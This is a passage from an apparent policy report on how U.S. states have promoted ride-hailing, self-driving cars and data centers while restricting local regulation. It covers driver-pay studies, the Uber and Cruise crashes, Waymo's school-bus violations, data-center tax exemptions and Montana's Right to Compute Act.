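In 2019 California legislators made it much harder for companies to classify workers as contractors. When a judge ordered Uber and Lyft to comply with the law in August 2020, both prepared to shut down across the state. An appeals court paused the order hours before the deadline. Gig companies then spent about $200 million on Proposition 22, a ballot measure to classify app-based drivers as contractors. Voters approved it that November with about 59 percent of the vote.

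Proposition 22 guarantees drivers 120 percent of the minimum wage, plus 30 cents a mile, adjusted for inflation. The wage guarantee covers only "engaged" time, from accepting a ride to finishing it. Drivers who work enough engaged hours also get money toward health insurance. Cities may not set their own rules on app drivers' pay, scheduling, benefits or dismissal. But the guarantee uses the local minimum wage where the ride begins, so a city can still raise the guarantee by raising the minimum wage for everyone.

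Drivers and a union challenged Proposition 22 in court, arguing that the state constitution gives the legislature, not voters, power over compensation for injured workers. The California Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in *Castellanos v. State of California* in July 2024. Legislators can change Proposition 22 only by a seven-eighths vote, but an appeals court had already struck down a clause that would have applied that requirement to a law on collective bargaining.

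In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that lets about 800,000 California ride-hailing drivers unionize while remaining contractors. Only a state could have done this safely, because contractors who negotiate prices together risk violating federal antitrust law. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that Seattle's attempt to give drivers bargaining rights did not have enough state backing to be exempt from that law. In return for the union law, Uber and Lyft got a companion law that cut the coverage they must carry for crashes caused by uninsured or underinsured drivers from $1 million to $60,000 per person and $300,000 per crash, so injured passengers and drivers bear more of the risk.

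Washington, Minnesota and California all barred city pay rules in exchange for a statewide minimum. In Washington and Minnesota, legislators negotiated the minimum after a city had set one at least as high. In California, the companies wrote the minimum.

### What drivers earn

New York City's pay standard, which took effect in February 2019, covers waiting time. Its formula divided rates of 63.1 cents a mile and 28.7 cents a minute by 58 percent, the share of working time that drivers had a passenger. A 30-minute trip of 7.5 miles paid about $23. The target was $17.22 an hour after expenses, and Parrott and Reich had estimated that 85 percent of the city's app drivers earned less than that.

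Koustas, Parrott and Reich (2020) used New York City's trip records to study the first year of its pay standard and found that drivers' pay rose by about 9 percent. Fares also rose, but they rose in Chicago too, which had no pay standard. The standard's effect is hard to separate from other changes, since the city had recently stopped issuing most new licenses for ride-hailing cars and the state added a congestion charge in Manhattan the same week the standard took effect. Because the formula raises the required rate when drivers are idle, the companies at times locked drivers out of the apps when demand was low, most recently on a large scale in 2024.

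Estimates of pay under Proposition 22 are much lower. Jacobs, Reich and colleagues (2024) analyzed trips from January 2022 by about 1,100 gig drivers in five metropolitan areas. The median passenger driver in the California areas netted about $7 an hour before tips and $9 with tips, when the state minimum wage was $15 for large employers. In 2022 the research group PolicyLink, working with a drivers' organization that opposed the measure, estimated $6.20 an hour from a much smaller sample.

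The companies report far higher figures because they count only engaged time. Lyft said its median U.S. driver grossed about $31 per engaged hour in late 2023, or about $23 after expenses. Both kinds of figure can be accurate. A driver who grosses $30 per engaged hour and has a ride 60 percent of the time grosses $18 per hour on the app. If the driver covers 15 miles in that hour and each mile costs 67 cents, the 2024 federal mileage rate for taxes, about $8 is left. If the driver would own the car anyway and counts only 30 cents a mile for fuel and wear, $13.50 is left.

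Two studies of Seattle drivers' pay in 2020 differed even more. Parrott and Reich estimated that drivers netted $9.73 an hour, while a Cornell University team using data from Uber and Lyft estimated $23.25. Waiting time should count as working time for full-time drivers, who cannot do much else with it, but this is less clear for someone who leaves the app on at home.

No good study compares driver pay in states that bar city pay standards with pay in states that don't. New York City raised driver pay without losing Uber, but it is Uber's largest American market, and a smaller city would have less bargaining power.

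### Traffic deaths and drunk driving

Ride-hailing puts more cars on the road, but it also gives people who have been drinking another way home. In *The Cost of Convenience*, Barrios, Hochberg and Yi compared American cities before and after ride-hailing arrived, using its different arrival dates. They found that traffic deaths rose by about 3 percent, or roughly a thousand a year nationally, and that traffic and new car registrations also increased.

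Uber has long argued that it reduces drunk driving, and the best evidence for this comes from Anderson and Davis (2021). Uber gave them monthly trip data for each census tract, an area of a few thousand people. They showed that the date Uber arrived explains less than 3 percent of the variation in how much people used it. Using trip numbers instead of arrival dates, they estimated that ride-hailing had cut alcohol-related traffic deaths by 6.1 percent and all traffic deaths by 4 percent, mostly at night and on weekends.

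The second study deserves more weight because it measures use much better, although Uber controlled access to the data. Its method also has a weakness, because ride-hailing may have grown fastest in neighborhoods where roads were becoming safer for other reasons. An earlier study by Brazil and Kirk (2016) found no association between Uber's arrival and traffic deaths in the 100 largest metropolitan areas.

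If Anderson and Davis are right, a city that drives Uber away may cause some deaths, and the companies' warnings about leaving deserve serious attention. But the finding is about whether ride-hailing is available, and ride-hailing could operate under most city rules. Neither study tests a limit on drivers' hours or an extra vehicle inspection, the parts of Austin's ordinance most likely to prevent crashes. Fingerprint checks are meant to prevent assaults by drivers, which crash records do not include. Texas cities had begun to try different versions of these rules, but the legislature voided them before researchers could compare the results.

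## Self-driving cars: states that invited testing and barred city rules

Self-driving cars are the closest precedent for laws on other AI systems. Software makes the decisions, and its developer can change it overnight in every city at once and holds most of the evidence about how well it works. The failures happen on public streets, so federal investigators have examined some of them in detail. Texas, Florida, Nevada, North Carolina and Tennessee are among the states that bar cities from regulating the cars. Arizona is the state best known for inviting companies to test them.

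### Arizona's invitation

In August 2015 Arizona Governor Doug Ducey ordered state agencies to support the testing and operation of self-driving cars. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*, a licensed driver had to monitor each car, and the state transportation department could add rules needed to support the cars. The order also created an oversight committee to advise the department and help advance the technology.

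On December 14, 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without the testing permit that California required. The permit cost $150, and twenty companies already had one, but permit holders had to report their crashes and how often a human driver had to take over. Uber argued that it needed no permit because an employee sat behind the wheel. A week later California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) revoked the registrations of Uber's sixteen cars, and the next day Uber put them on a truck to Arizona.

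Arizona Governor Doug Ducey welcomed Uber's self-driving cars with "open arms and wide open roads". The Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) advertised the state as ideal for testing partly because it required no special permits. Emails the Guardian later obtained showed Uber had already been testing quietly in Phoenix since August, with the governor's office informed.

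### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's Volvos hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. The software was driving, with an Uber employee in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot make rules, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

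The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, more than enough time to stop. But the software could not classify anyone as a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It switched between labeling Herzberg a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the label changed it discarded its record of her movement, so it could not predict her path. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and the car was still going 39 miles an hour when it struck her.

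Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was in control. Volvo simulated twenty variations of the crash and found that its system would have prevented seventeen of them. That left the employee to prevent the crash, but the employee had spent about a third of the trip looking down and looked up about a second before the impact.

The NTSB named the employee's distraction by a cellphone as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks and supervising its operators poorly. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, and the previous fall it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The crash also happened partly because Herzberg, who had taken drugs, was crossing outside a crosswalk, and partly because Arizona's transportation department had not overseen the testing adequately.

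California's permit might not have prevented the crash, because the state did not inspect companies' braking software either. But California would have required Uber to report how often humans intervened in its cars' driving, which Arizona did not, and those reports would have been a warning. The New York Times reported that in early 2018 Uber's cars were struggling to drive 13 miles between interventions, while Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had reported an average of about 5,600 miles in California. Companies count interventions differently, but that does not explain a 400-fold gap.

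Governor Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. Two months later Uber closed its Arizona operation and kept smaller ones in Pittsburgh and California, according to METRO Magazine. That fall Ducey announced an institute to study how to test self-driving cars, and his chief of staff said the state had not been wrong to allow testing before it had the answers.

The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit an application before testing, including a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators, and have experts review each one. The board also criticized the state for taking no such steps in the twenty months after the crash. In 2021 the legislature instead wrote into law much of an order that Ducey signed in March 2018, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*. That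 order relied on companies to certify in writing that their driverless cars could obey traffic law and stop safely after a failure.

### Texas and the school buses

The Texas law of 2017 barred both cities and state agencies from regulating self-driving cars, so for eight years no official in Texas could add to the statute's few safety conditions. Supporters wanted "regulatory certainty" for developers, according to the Texas House Research Organization. The legislature passed the law in the same session as its ban on local ride-hailing rules, a year after Austin's voters insisted on fingerprint checks for Uber and Lyft drivers.

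In September 2023, about twenty driverless cars belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, jammed a street near the University of Texas at Austin. The city could complain to the company but could not limit its cars. The cars left Austin's streets five weeks later because of a decision in California.

Waymo began offering rides to the public in Austin through Uber's app in March 2025. That fall, the Austin school district's bus cameras recorded Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. According to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026), the district recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta reported six. The cars often slowed or stopped, then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

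The school district could issue citations, since Texas traffic law treats the owner of a driving system as the driver. The fine for a first offense of passing a school bus is $500 to $1,250, a trivial amount for Waymo. The district could also publish its videos and ask for help. It asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours when buses pick up and drop off children, and Waymo refused. Neither the district nor the city could order a pause, and at the time the state could not either, because its new permit system was not yet in force.

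The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, opened an investigation in October 2025. Waymo updated the software on all the affected cars by November 17 and filed a recall in December. The Austin school district brought out buses so that Waymo could record their lights and stop arms. In January 2026, Waymo cars again passed stopped school buses in Austin. The NTSB found that in one case the car had prompted a remote worker to check whether the bus's signals were on, and the worker had wrongly answered no.

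On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars to determine whether the recall had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the software update, and that the agency has not disclosed the total. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March. That period includes summer vacation but also the first months of a new school year, so the problem may have become rarer.

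Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, and state school transportation directors estimated that they did so more than 40 million times in the United States in the 2022–23 school year. Waymo's cars may well do it less often per mile, but nobody outside the company and NHTSA has the figures to check. However, one software flaw affects every car in the fleet. The Austin district found the flaw with its own cameras, and a regulator with the power to restrict the cars' hours could have removed most of the risk in a day.

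Texas now has such a regulator. The permit system that the legislature passed in 2025 became enforceable on May 28, 2026, according to the Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, and the department can suspend or restrict a company's permit. The department also opened an online complaint process when enforcement began, according to its *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). It will review complaints about driving that could cause serious injury or death and is unlikely to act on others, according to The Dallas Express. Illegally passing a school bus should meet that threshold, but blocking a fire engine for two minutes might not.

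Cities still have poor information about the cars. ABC13's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) found that Houston has no public record of incidents. Austin's dashboard of unvalidated reports listed only one collision for the first months of 2026, probably a large undercount.

### California and the loss of Cruise's permits

Cities in California have no more power over self-driving cars than Texas cities do. California's DMV licenses the cars, and its Public Utilities Commission licenses the passenger service. In August 2023 the commission voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge fares at all hours throughout San Francisco. The city's fire chief had objected that the cars kept getting in the way of emergency crews.

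On October 2 a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over to the curb, dragging her about twenty feet. Cruise's staff showed state officials a video of the crash but did not point out the dragging, and the company later admitted that it had given NHTSA a false report. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented the facts.

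Two days later Cruise stopped running its driverless cars in every state. Austin, Houston and Phoenix benefited from a decision that no Texas official had the power to make. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

San Francisco's position has improved only slightly. A bill to let California cities regulate driverless cars failed in 2024. A law that took effect in July 2026 lets police send a company a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must pass the notice to the DMV. The law also requires the cars to leave an area when emergency crews ask. Waymo cars stalled across San Francisco during a power failure in December 2025 and were part of the traffic jams on July 4, 2026. That month the city took its complaints to federal officials (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*).

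### How safe the cars are

The best argument for permissive states is that the cars may be much safer than human drivers, in which case delaying them leads to more deaths. The evidence that they are safer is strong for Waymo and weak for its competitors.

In a study conducted by Waymo employees, Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, with estimates of how often human drivers crash in the same places. Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. They also had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries, though this figure is based on very few crashes and has a wide margin of error. Waymo's tally through September 2025 covered 127 million miles and gave similar results.

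Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, compared liability claims because people often don't report minor crashes to the police. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for injury, while human drivers would have had about 78 and 26. Swiss Re has worked closely with Waymo, although insurers generally have no reason to overstate the cars' safety.

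These studies cover too few miles to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. Kalra and Paddock (2016), at the RAND Corporation, calculated how many miles that would take. If human drivers cause *r* deaths per mile, a fleet with the same death rate has a chance of about *e* to the power −*rn* of driving *n* miles without a death. This chance falls below 5 percent only when *n* is more than about 3/*r*. The United States has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that it was safer than people. The reductions in serious injuries still make it likely that the cars cause fewer deaths.

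Independent researchers have had less data. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), at the University of Central Florida, matched 2,100 crashes of cars with automated driving or driver assistance against about 35,000 crashes of ordinary cars. The automated cars were less likely to crash in most situations but about five times as likely to crash at dawn or dusk and twice as likely when turning. But the researchers had no mileage data for either group, and they combined robotaxis with human-driven cars that had driver assistance, so their results are of little use for judging Waymo.

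A fleet with a low overall collision rate can also have a dangerous flaw. In September 2023 Cruise reported that its cars had 65 percent fewer collisions over their first million driverless miles than human ride-hailing drivers, based on a benchmark that university researchers had developed. A month later one of its cars dragged the woman in San Francisco.

Waymo's record weakens the case for banning self-driving cars, but it does not show that looser rules made the cars safer or brought them sooner, since most of its miles came from Phoenix, which required no permit, and San Francisco, which required several. The record also does not apply to Tesla, which began a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat and redacted its crash descriptions in the reports it filed that year.

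Waymo's safety also depends on how it handles the errors that remain. In January 2026, one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB, which is investigating, said the child reported minor injuries. Waymo said its car braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. If that is right, the car did better than most people would have, although driving more slowly near the school would have been better still.

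### Federal bills

Congress has tried to pass a law on self-driving cars since 2017, when a bill passed the House but not the Senate. The current bill, the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, would require every manufacturer to write a safety case, an argument supported by evidence that its driving system is safe enough to use. The manufacturer would keep this document and give it to NHTSA on request, but the agency would not have to approve it before the cars went on the road.

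Once a manufacturer had a safety case, no state or city could enforce a law that "prohibits in whole or in part" the sale of its cars or their introduction into interstate commerce. States also could not require companies to report crashes to them. Companies would instead report serious crashes and their quarterly mileage to a federal database. NHTSA does not collect that mileage now, and nobody outside the companies can calculate a crash rate without it, so this would be an improvement.

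But the database would cover only crashes, so it would omit a robotaxi that passes a school bus without hitting anyone. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that a January draft had this limit and required less reporting than NHTSA already does.

States would keep their power over traffic laws, registration, insurance and congestion. A revised text, U.S. Congress' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), would also let them regulate the operation of vehicles, but only in ways "unrelated to the design, construction, or performance" of the driving system. California would probably lose the power it used to suspend Cruise, because it acted on how the company's cars performed. The state could argue that its DMV controls the use of roads and not the sale of cars, and a court would have to decide. The bill would change little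 for Texas cities, which already lack such power, but it could threaten the state's new permits.

Injured people could still sue, since the bill provides that a safety case does not exempt a company from liability under judge-made common law. Courts blocked the air bag suit in *Geier* despite such a clause, but they blocked it and the Roundup claim because federal regulators had made a deliberate choice about the product. Under this bill, NHTSA would not have approved anything.

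In February members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 12 to 11 to advance the bill. Representative Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had cosponsored it, withdrew her support and voted no (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). By June the committee still had no bipartisan agreement (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*).

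A highway bill that covers self-driving trucks has gone further. The House Transportation Committee voted 62 to 2 for it in May, and it would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a safety standard for the trucks. Manufacturers would have to show that a truck drives at least as safely as a person, and a human would have to be on board when it carried hazardous materials or mainly children. The bill would also confirm that existing federal preemption of state truck safety rules applies to self-driving trucks. In July the committee's chairman, Sam Graves, said the bill would not reach the House floor until after the August recess (Ogozalek (2026), in *Graves*), and Congress does not appear to have passed it or the SELF DRIVE Act since.

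Federal officials may displace state rules without either bill. In September the U.S. Department of Transportation promised the first federal safety standards for how well automated cars drive, in *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*. Under the existing vehicle safety law, once NHTSA sets a standard for some aspect of a car's performance, states may enforce only an identical one. Such a standard would at least replace the state rules it displaced with a federal one.

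### Why companies went where they did

Uber's move to Arizona is the clearest case of a company moving to escape a rule. It had sixteen cars and few customers, so it lost almost nothing by leaving. Even in this case, Arizona had other attractions. Ducey had courted the company, as GBH's *Arizona governor helped make state wild west for driverless cars* (2018) reported, and Smart Cities Dive noted that both Arizona and California had good roads and mild weather.

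Rules mattered less to where companies operated once they had a service to sell. In November 2025 Waymo had about 2,500 robotaxis, with roughly 1,000 in the San Francisco area, 700 in Los Angeles, 500 in Phoenix and 200 in Austin. Although California required more of Waymo than any other state where the company operated, California had two-thirds of the fleet because it has large, rich cities with expensive rides and little snow.

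Waymo's expansion into Texas, Florida and Georgia is harder to interpret, since those states have light rules, warm weather and fast-growing cities. Trucks give better evidence that rules matter. Aurora began running driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston in May 2025, when California barred all self-driving trucks of more than 10,000 pounds from its roads. But the route is also one of the country's busiest for freight, which may partly explain why Aurora chose it.

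Companies seem to accept a permit requirement in a market they want, but an outright ban keeps them out. New York City is the largest taxi market in the country, but state law requires a person behind the wheel. In February 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal to allow commercial robotaxis outside the city, and Waymo could test its cars in the city only with an employee on board.

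## Data centers: state incentives, right-to-compute laws and local limits

Data centers house the servers that train and run AI models and host most other online services. Nearly every state subsidizes them, but most still let a town refuse one. In the earlier cases, legislatures usually promoted a technology and barred local limits at about the same time. Most have only promoted data centers, but Montana and West Virginia have gone further.

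### The sales-tax exemption

Companies normally pay sales tax on the servers they buy. A large data center holds billions of dollars' worth of servers and replaces them about every five years, so an exemption saves its owner a lot of money. Miller (2026), in *State Responses to Data Center Growth*, counted 37 states with data-center incentives in February 2026. All 37 waived sales tax on at least some purchases, and eleven also waived it on electricity. McWard (2026), in *Data Centers*, put the number of states with incentives at 38 by May.

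Virginia has the most data centers of any state and publishes detailed accounts of their tax exemption. A company buying $1 billion worth of servers there would owe $58.5 million in sales and use tax at the average rate implied by the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026), but a company that qualifies for the exemption pays none of it. To qualify, a company must generally invest at least $150 million and create 50 well-paid jobs (Wingfield, *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*, 2026). If that company created only 50 jobs, the exemption would cost $1.17 million per job.

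In the fiscal year that ended in June 2025, data center operators in Virginia reported $33.2 billion of exempt purchases, $1.94 billion in tax savings and 1,610 new jobs, but no state agency checked their reports.

The state's model predicts that the company in the example, its building and its workers would generate about $30 million in state taxes and $63 million in local taxes over five years. The state's auditors, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), similarly found that Virginia recovers about 48 cents in state revenue for each dollar it gives up. Most of the gain therefore goes to the counties through property taxes, which gave them a strong reason to approve data centers without a state order.

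In the model, all of this investment results from the exemption. Some of it would have come anyway, and without the exemption Virginia would also have collected sales tax on it. Over two years of purchases, the modeled net gain with the exemption is $2.1 billion. If every project had come without it, the state and its localities would have collected $8.6 billion. The exemption therefore loses money if more than about a quarter of the investment would have come regardless. JLARC estimated in 2019 that 10 percent would have, partly because so many other states offer the same kind of exemption.

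South Dakota had a small test of this in 2026, when legislators rejected incentives for data centers. One developer dropped a project in Deuel County for that reason, and another kept its plans for Sioux Falls, according to the South Dakota Legislative Research Council's *Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026). One in two is well above 10 percent, but two projects are too few to prove much.

In Texas, the cost of the exemption is projected to grow from $14.6 million in the 2014–15 budget period to $3.3 billion in 2028–29, according to the Texas *Senate Committee on Finance Minutes* (2026). The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the state comptroller had found a high rate of noncompliance among the data centers it audited. At least 14 states do not disclose what their data center subsidies cost, according to *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026) by the Center on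 Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group that wants to end the subsidies.

### Cuts in 2025 and 2026

Minnesota partly withdrew its tax exemption for data centers' electricity in 2025. In 2026, bills to repeal or restrict subsidies appeared in at least 25 states and passed in eight. Only Maine repealed all of its tax subsidies for data centers. Washington ended its exemption for replacement servers at existing data centers in July 2026, according to Uptime Institute's *US states rethink tax breaks amid rising scrutiny and costs* (2026).

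Governors also acted without their legislatures. Ohio's Mike DeWine announced in May that the state would stop considering new exemptions while it studied the industry's growth, according to Venable's *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs* (2026). Thomson Reuters reported similar steps in Illinois, Nebraska and Massachusetts, which had created its incentive only in 2025.

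Virginia's legislators considered ending the state's exemption but kept it, and added a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centers' electricity use until June 2028. A data center that draws 100 megawatts around the clock, about as much as 80,000 homes, would owe $9.6 million a year. The exemption saves much more, $58.5 million on each billion dollars of servers.

### Montana's Right to Compute Act

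In April 2025 Montana became the first state to pass a right-to-compute law. Barkley and Chinault of the Abundance Institute, which campaigns for such laws, argue that people should be free to use computers for lawful purposes unless the government can justify a specific restriction. One of their main worries is that rules will apply to an AI system because of the computing power behind it, before anyone has shown harm. They cite SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the largest AI models, which the governor vetoed.

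The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) begins with a finding that the state constitution's protections for property and free expression include a right to own and use computing tools. Its main clause requires government restrictions on the private, lawful use of "computational resources" to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Courts usually reserve this test, called strict scrutiny, for laws that limit speech or treat people differently by race. In ordinary zoning cases, courts require only that the rule have a reasonable connection to a legitimate purpose.

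The act's definitions are broad. Computational resources include hardware, software, algorithms, networks and "infrastructure", and restrictions include any law, ordinance, permit, test or condition that limits their common or intended use. The act covers every unit of government in Montana, including the state, counties, cities and towns.

It also lists four interests that count as compelling, though others may qualify:

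- making sure that critical infrastructure run by AI has a risk management policy
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people from those who knowingly distribute deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content
- preventing or stopping "common law nuisances created by physical datacenter infrastructure"

A nuisance, in common law, is a substantial and unreasonable interference with other people's use of their land. A Montana county could probably act against a data center whose generators keep the neighbors awake. It would have more trouble defending a limit on water use, or a pause adopted before any company had applied to build, because there may be no nuisance and a less restrictive measure might be enough. The county could argue that zoning controls where a building goes, not how the computers inside are used, and the law's text is unclear enough that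 a court could agree.

The clause has another ambiguity, because it describes restrictions on computing "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". A court could apply the strict test only to restrictions that infringe a constitutional right. Such restrictions would often have faced a demanding test already, so the act would change little. A court could instead read the clause to mean that every restriction on computing infringes those rights by definition, and the act would then apply very broadly.

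A separate section covers AI that controls critical infrastructure. After putting such a system into use, the deployer must write a "reasonable" risk management policy that considers a recognized framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The act does not require the deployer to file the policy with anyone, sets no deadline or penalty, and accepts a plan written under federal rules instead. The duty covers only AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision", which the act does not define.

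An earlier text from the Montana Legislature was much stricter on deployers. They would have had to be able to switch off the AI's control and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time, and to test their risk management policy and review it every year. Legislators removed the shutdown requirement and the words that would have limited the compelling interests to public health and safety. The second change gives governments more room to justify a restriction.

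### A limit on government or on towns

Montana's act binds both the state and its cities, but in practice it binds cities more tightly. The legislature can repeal the act, make an exception to it, or declare in a new law that the new law meets the act's test. Counties and state agencies can't do any of these things. The legislature would be held to the right to compute only if a court ruled that the constitution contains it.

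The act is also asymmetric because it applies only to government actions that restrict computing. A Montana town may offer a data center cheap land, a tax break or a same-day permit without anyone having to show that the help is necessary. But the act lacks the fines and damages in Florida's gun law, so a town that violates it would probably lose only its ordinance. Injury lawsuits are probably still allowed too, since its definition of government action covers rules that a government entity has "enacted".

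ALEC, the association behind the model ban on local pesticide rules, also has a model *Right to Compute Act*. It repeats most of Montana's text, including the four compelling interests, but omits the duty to write a risk management policy. A state that adopted the model could still require such a policy later, but the model itself would not replace the rules it blocked.

Other states have been slower to pass right-to-compute laws. New Hampshire's house rejected a constitutional amendment on the subject, and a 2026 bill there did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). An Ohio House committee approved an amended bill in June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025). South Carolina legislators also introduced a bill. Barkley and Chinault list only Montana's law as enacted.

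In July 2025, ALEC members adopted a related model law that would stop states from enacting taxes that unfairly disadvantage AI, according to *Taxing Bias* (2025) by the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which drafted the model. Such a law might block an electricity tax like Virginia's while leaving the exemption for servers in place.

### Local bans and attempts to override them

By October 2026, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had paused or banned data centers, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). Residents object to the noise, the emissions and the demand for water and electricity. Voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centers by November 4, 46 of them in favor of tighter control, according to Greenwood's *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (2026). A week after the election,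 Boise, Idaho, imposed an immediate moratorium on "mega data centers", although no company had applied to build one.

State governments have done less to stop these local bans than they did to stop local limits on ride-hailing. The clearest override is a 2025 West Virginia law that created "microgrid" districts, where data centers can buy electricity from their own power plants, free from local zoning and electric rate regulation (Fortune, 2025). Governor Patrick Morrisey said it would put the state "in a class of its own" for attracting data centers. Local leaders in Tennessee say state law also limits their power over data centers, according to The Nashville Focal's *Tennessee Lawmakers to Weigh Data Center Rules as Local Governments Push Back* (2026).

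San Marcos became the first Texas city to ban data centers through its zoning code, and State Senator Paul Bettencourt promised to challenge the ban (Hallas, 2026, *First Texas city to ban data centers faces promise of legal challenge*). Yet Texas's governor and lieutenant governor have questioned the state's tax break for data centers. New York State halted construction of large new data centers, and Maine's legislature passed a moratorium that the governor vetoed.

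*Federalism will save the data centers* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that states will not rescue the industry from local limits. Many states have overridden local zoning to allow more housing, because state legislators tend to favor growth more than town councils do, but states and towns are both tightening the rules on data centers. The article describes federal help as more likely and cites the 1996 law on cell antennas as a precedent. President Trump has said that communities that reject data centers will end up "backwards and poor", although his December 2025 executive order against state AI laws made an exception for most data-center rules. By contrast, Representative Rob Bresnahan, a Pennsylvania Republican, has proposed a bill to protect towns that refuse a data center from developers' lawsuits, according to Ripon Advance's *Bresnahan’s Local Control Protection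 Act addresses data center development* (2026).

Data center developers have begun suing local governments over bans and moratoriums, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums*. They claim that officials exceeded their authority or denied developers due process and equal protection.

The bans have had little effect on the amount of construction so far. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the delayed capacity at 2.3 gigawatts, compared with 38 gigawatts due to open in 2027. One reason is that many places acted before anyone had proposed a project (Data Center Watch 2026, *Briefing 09/24/2026*). The count also leaves out data centers that companies would have proposed in a town without the ban. Those companies can usually find a site in another county, so for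 now the bans probably affect where data centers are built more than how many are built.

### Memphis and Southaven

In 2024 Elon Musk's AI company xAI opened a data center called Colossus in a former appliance factory in southwest Memphis to train its Grok models. The project quickly outgrew the local power supply, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. Such turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and the site is near neighborhoods that already had heavy industry.

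Several public bodies kept the power to regulate the site. The Shelby County Health Department enforces the federal Clean Air Act in Memphis. The city's utility supplies electricity and water. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, has to approve very large customers, and it approved 150 megawatts for xAI in November 2024.

The health department said turbines needed no permit if they stayed in one place for less than a year. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which works with residents, counted 35 turbines on the site in aerial photographs. In July, after xAI had been running turbines for about a year, the department issued a permit for 15 of them, with emission limits. xAI also said it would build a plant to recycle wastewater for cooling, which would spare the aquifer that supplies the city's drinking water.

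xAI put the turbines for its next data center a few miles away, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi's environmental regulators also let temporary turbines run without a permit, and in March 2026 the state's permit board approved 41 permanent ones. In April, the NAACP sued over turbines that were already running. Mississippi had also certified a planned xAI data center in Southaven for a sales-tax exemption, so the state was promoting the project while deciding on its permits.

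The Memphis city council took up broader limits only in 2026, two years after Colossus opened. A proposed 18-month moratorium on large data centers failed 6–6, and on October 20 the council passed a 135-day pause 7–5. A draft of the ordinance listed backup generators, water, noise and air quality among the concerns. The pause gives the city time to write zoning standards for later projects.

Memphis and Shelby County had much more legal power over xAI than Austin has over Waymo, but officials used it late, and a private group using an airplane gathered the most important facts. Residents' complaints still led to enforceable limits on 15 turbines because the Clean Air Act required a permit and allowed residents to sue, whereas Austin's school district could only ask Waymo to stay off the roads.

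### Risks that leave the site

The harms at issue in Memphis are local. Nitrogen oxides from a turbine mostly affect people in the surrounding region, a well draws on a particular aquifer, and a new power line raises bills for one utility's customers. County and state officials can measure these harms and answer to most of the people affected. A data center's neighbors also know things a distant regulator would miss, such as how loud the turbines are at night.

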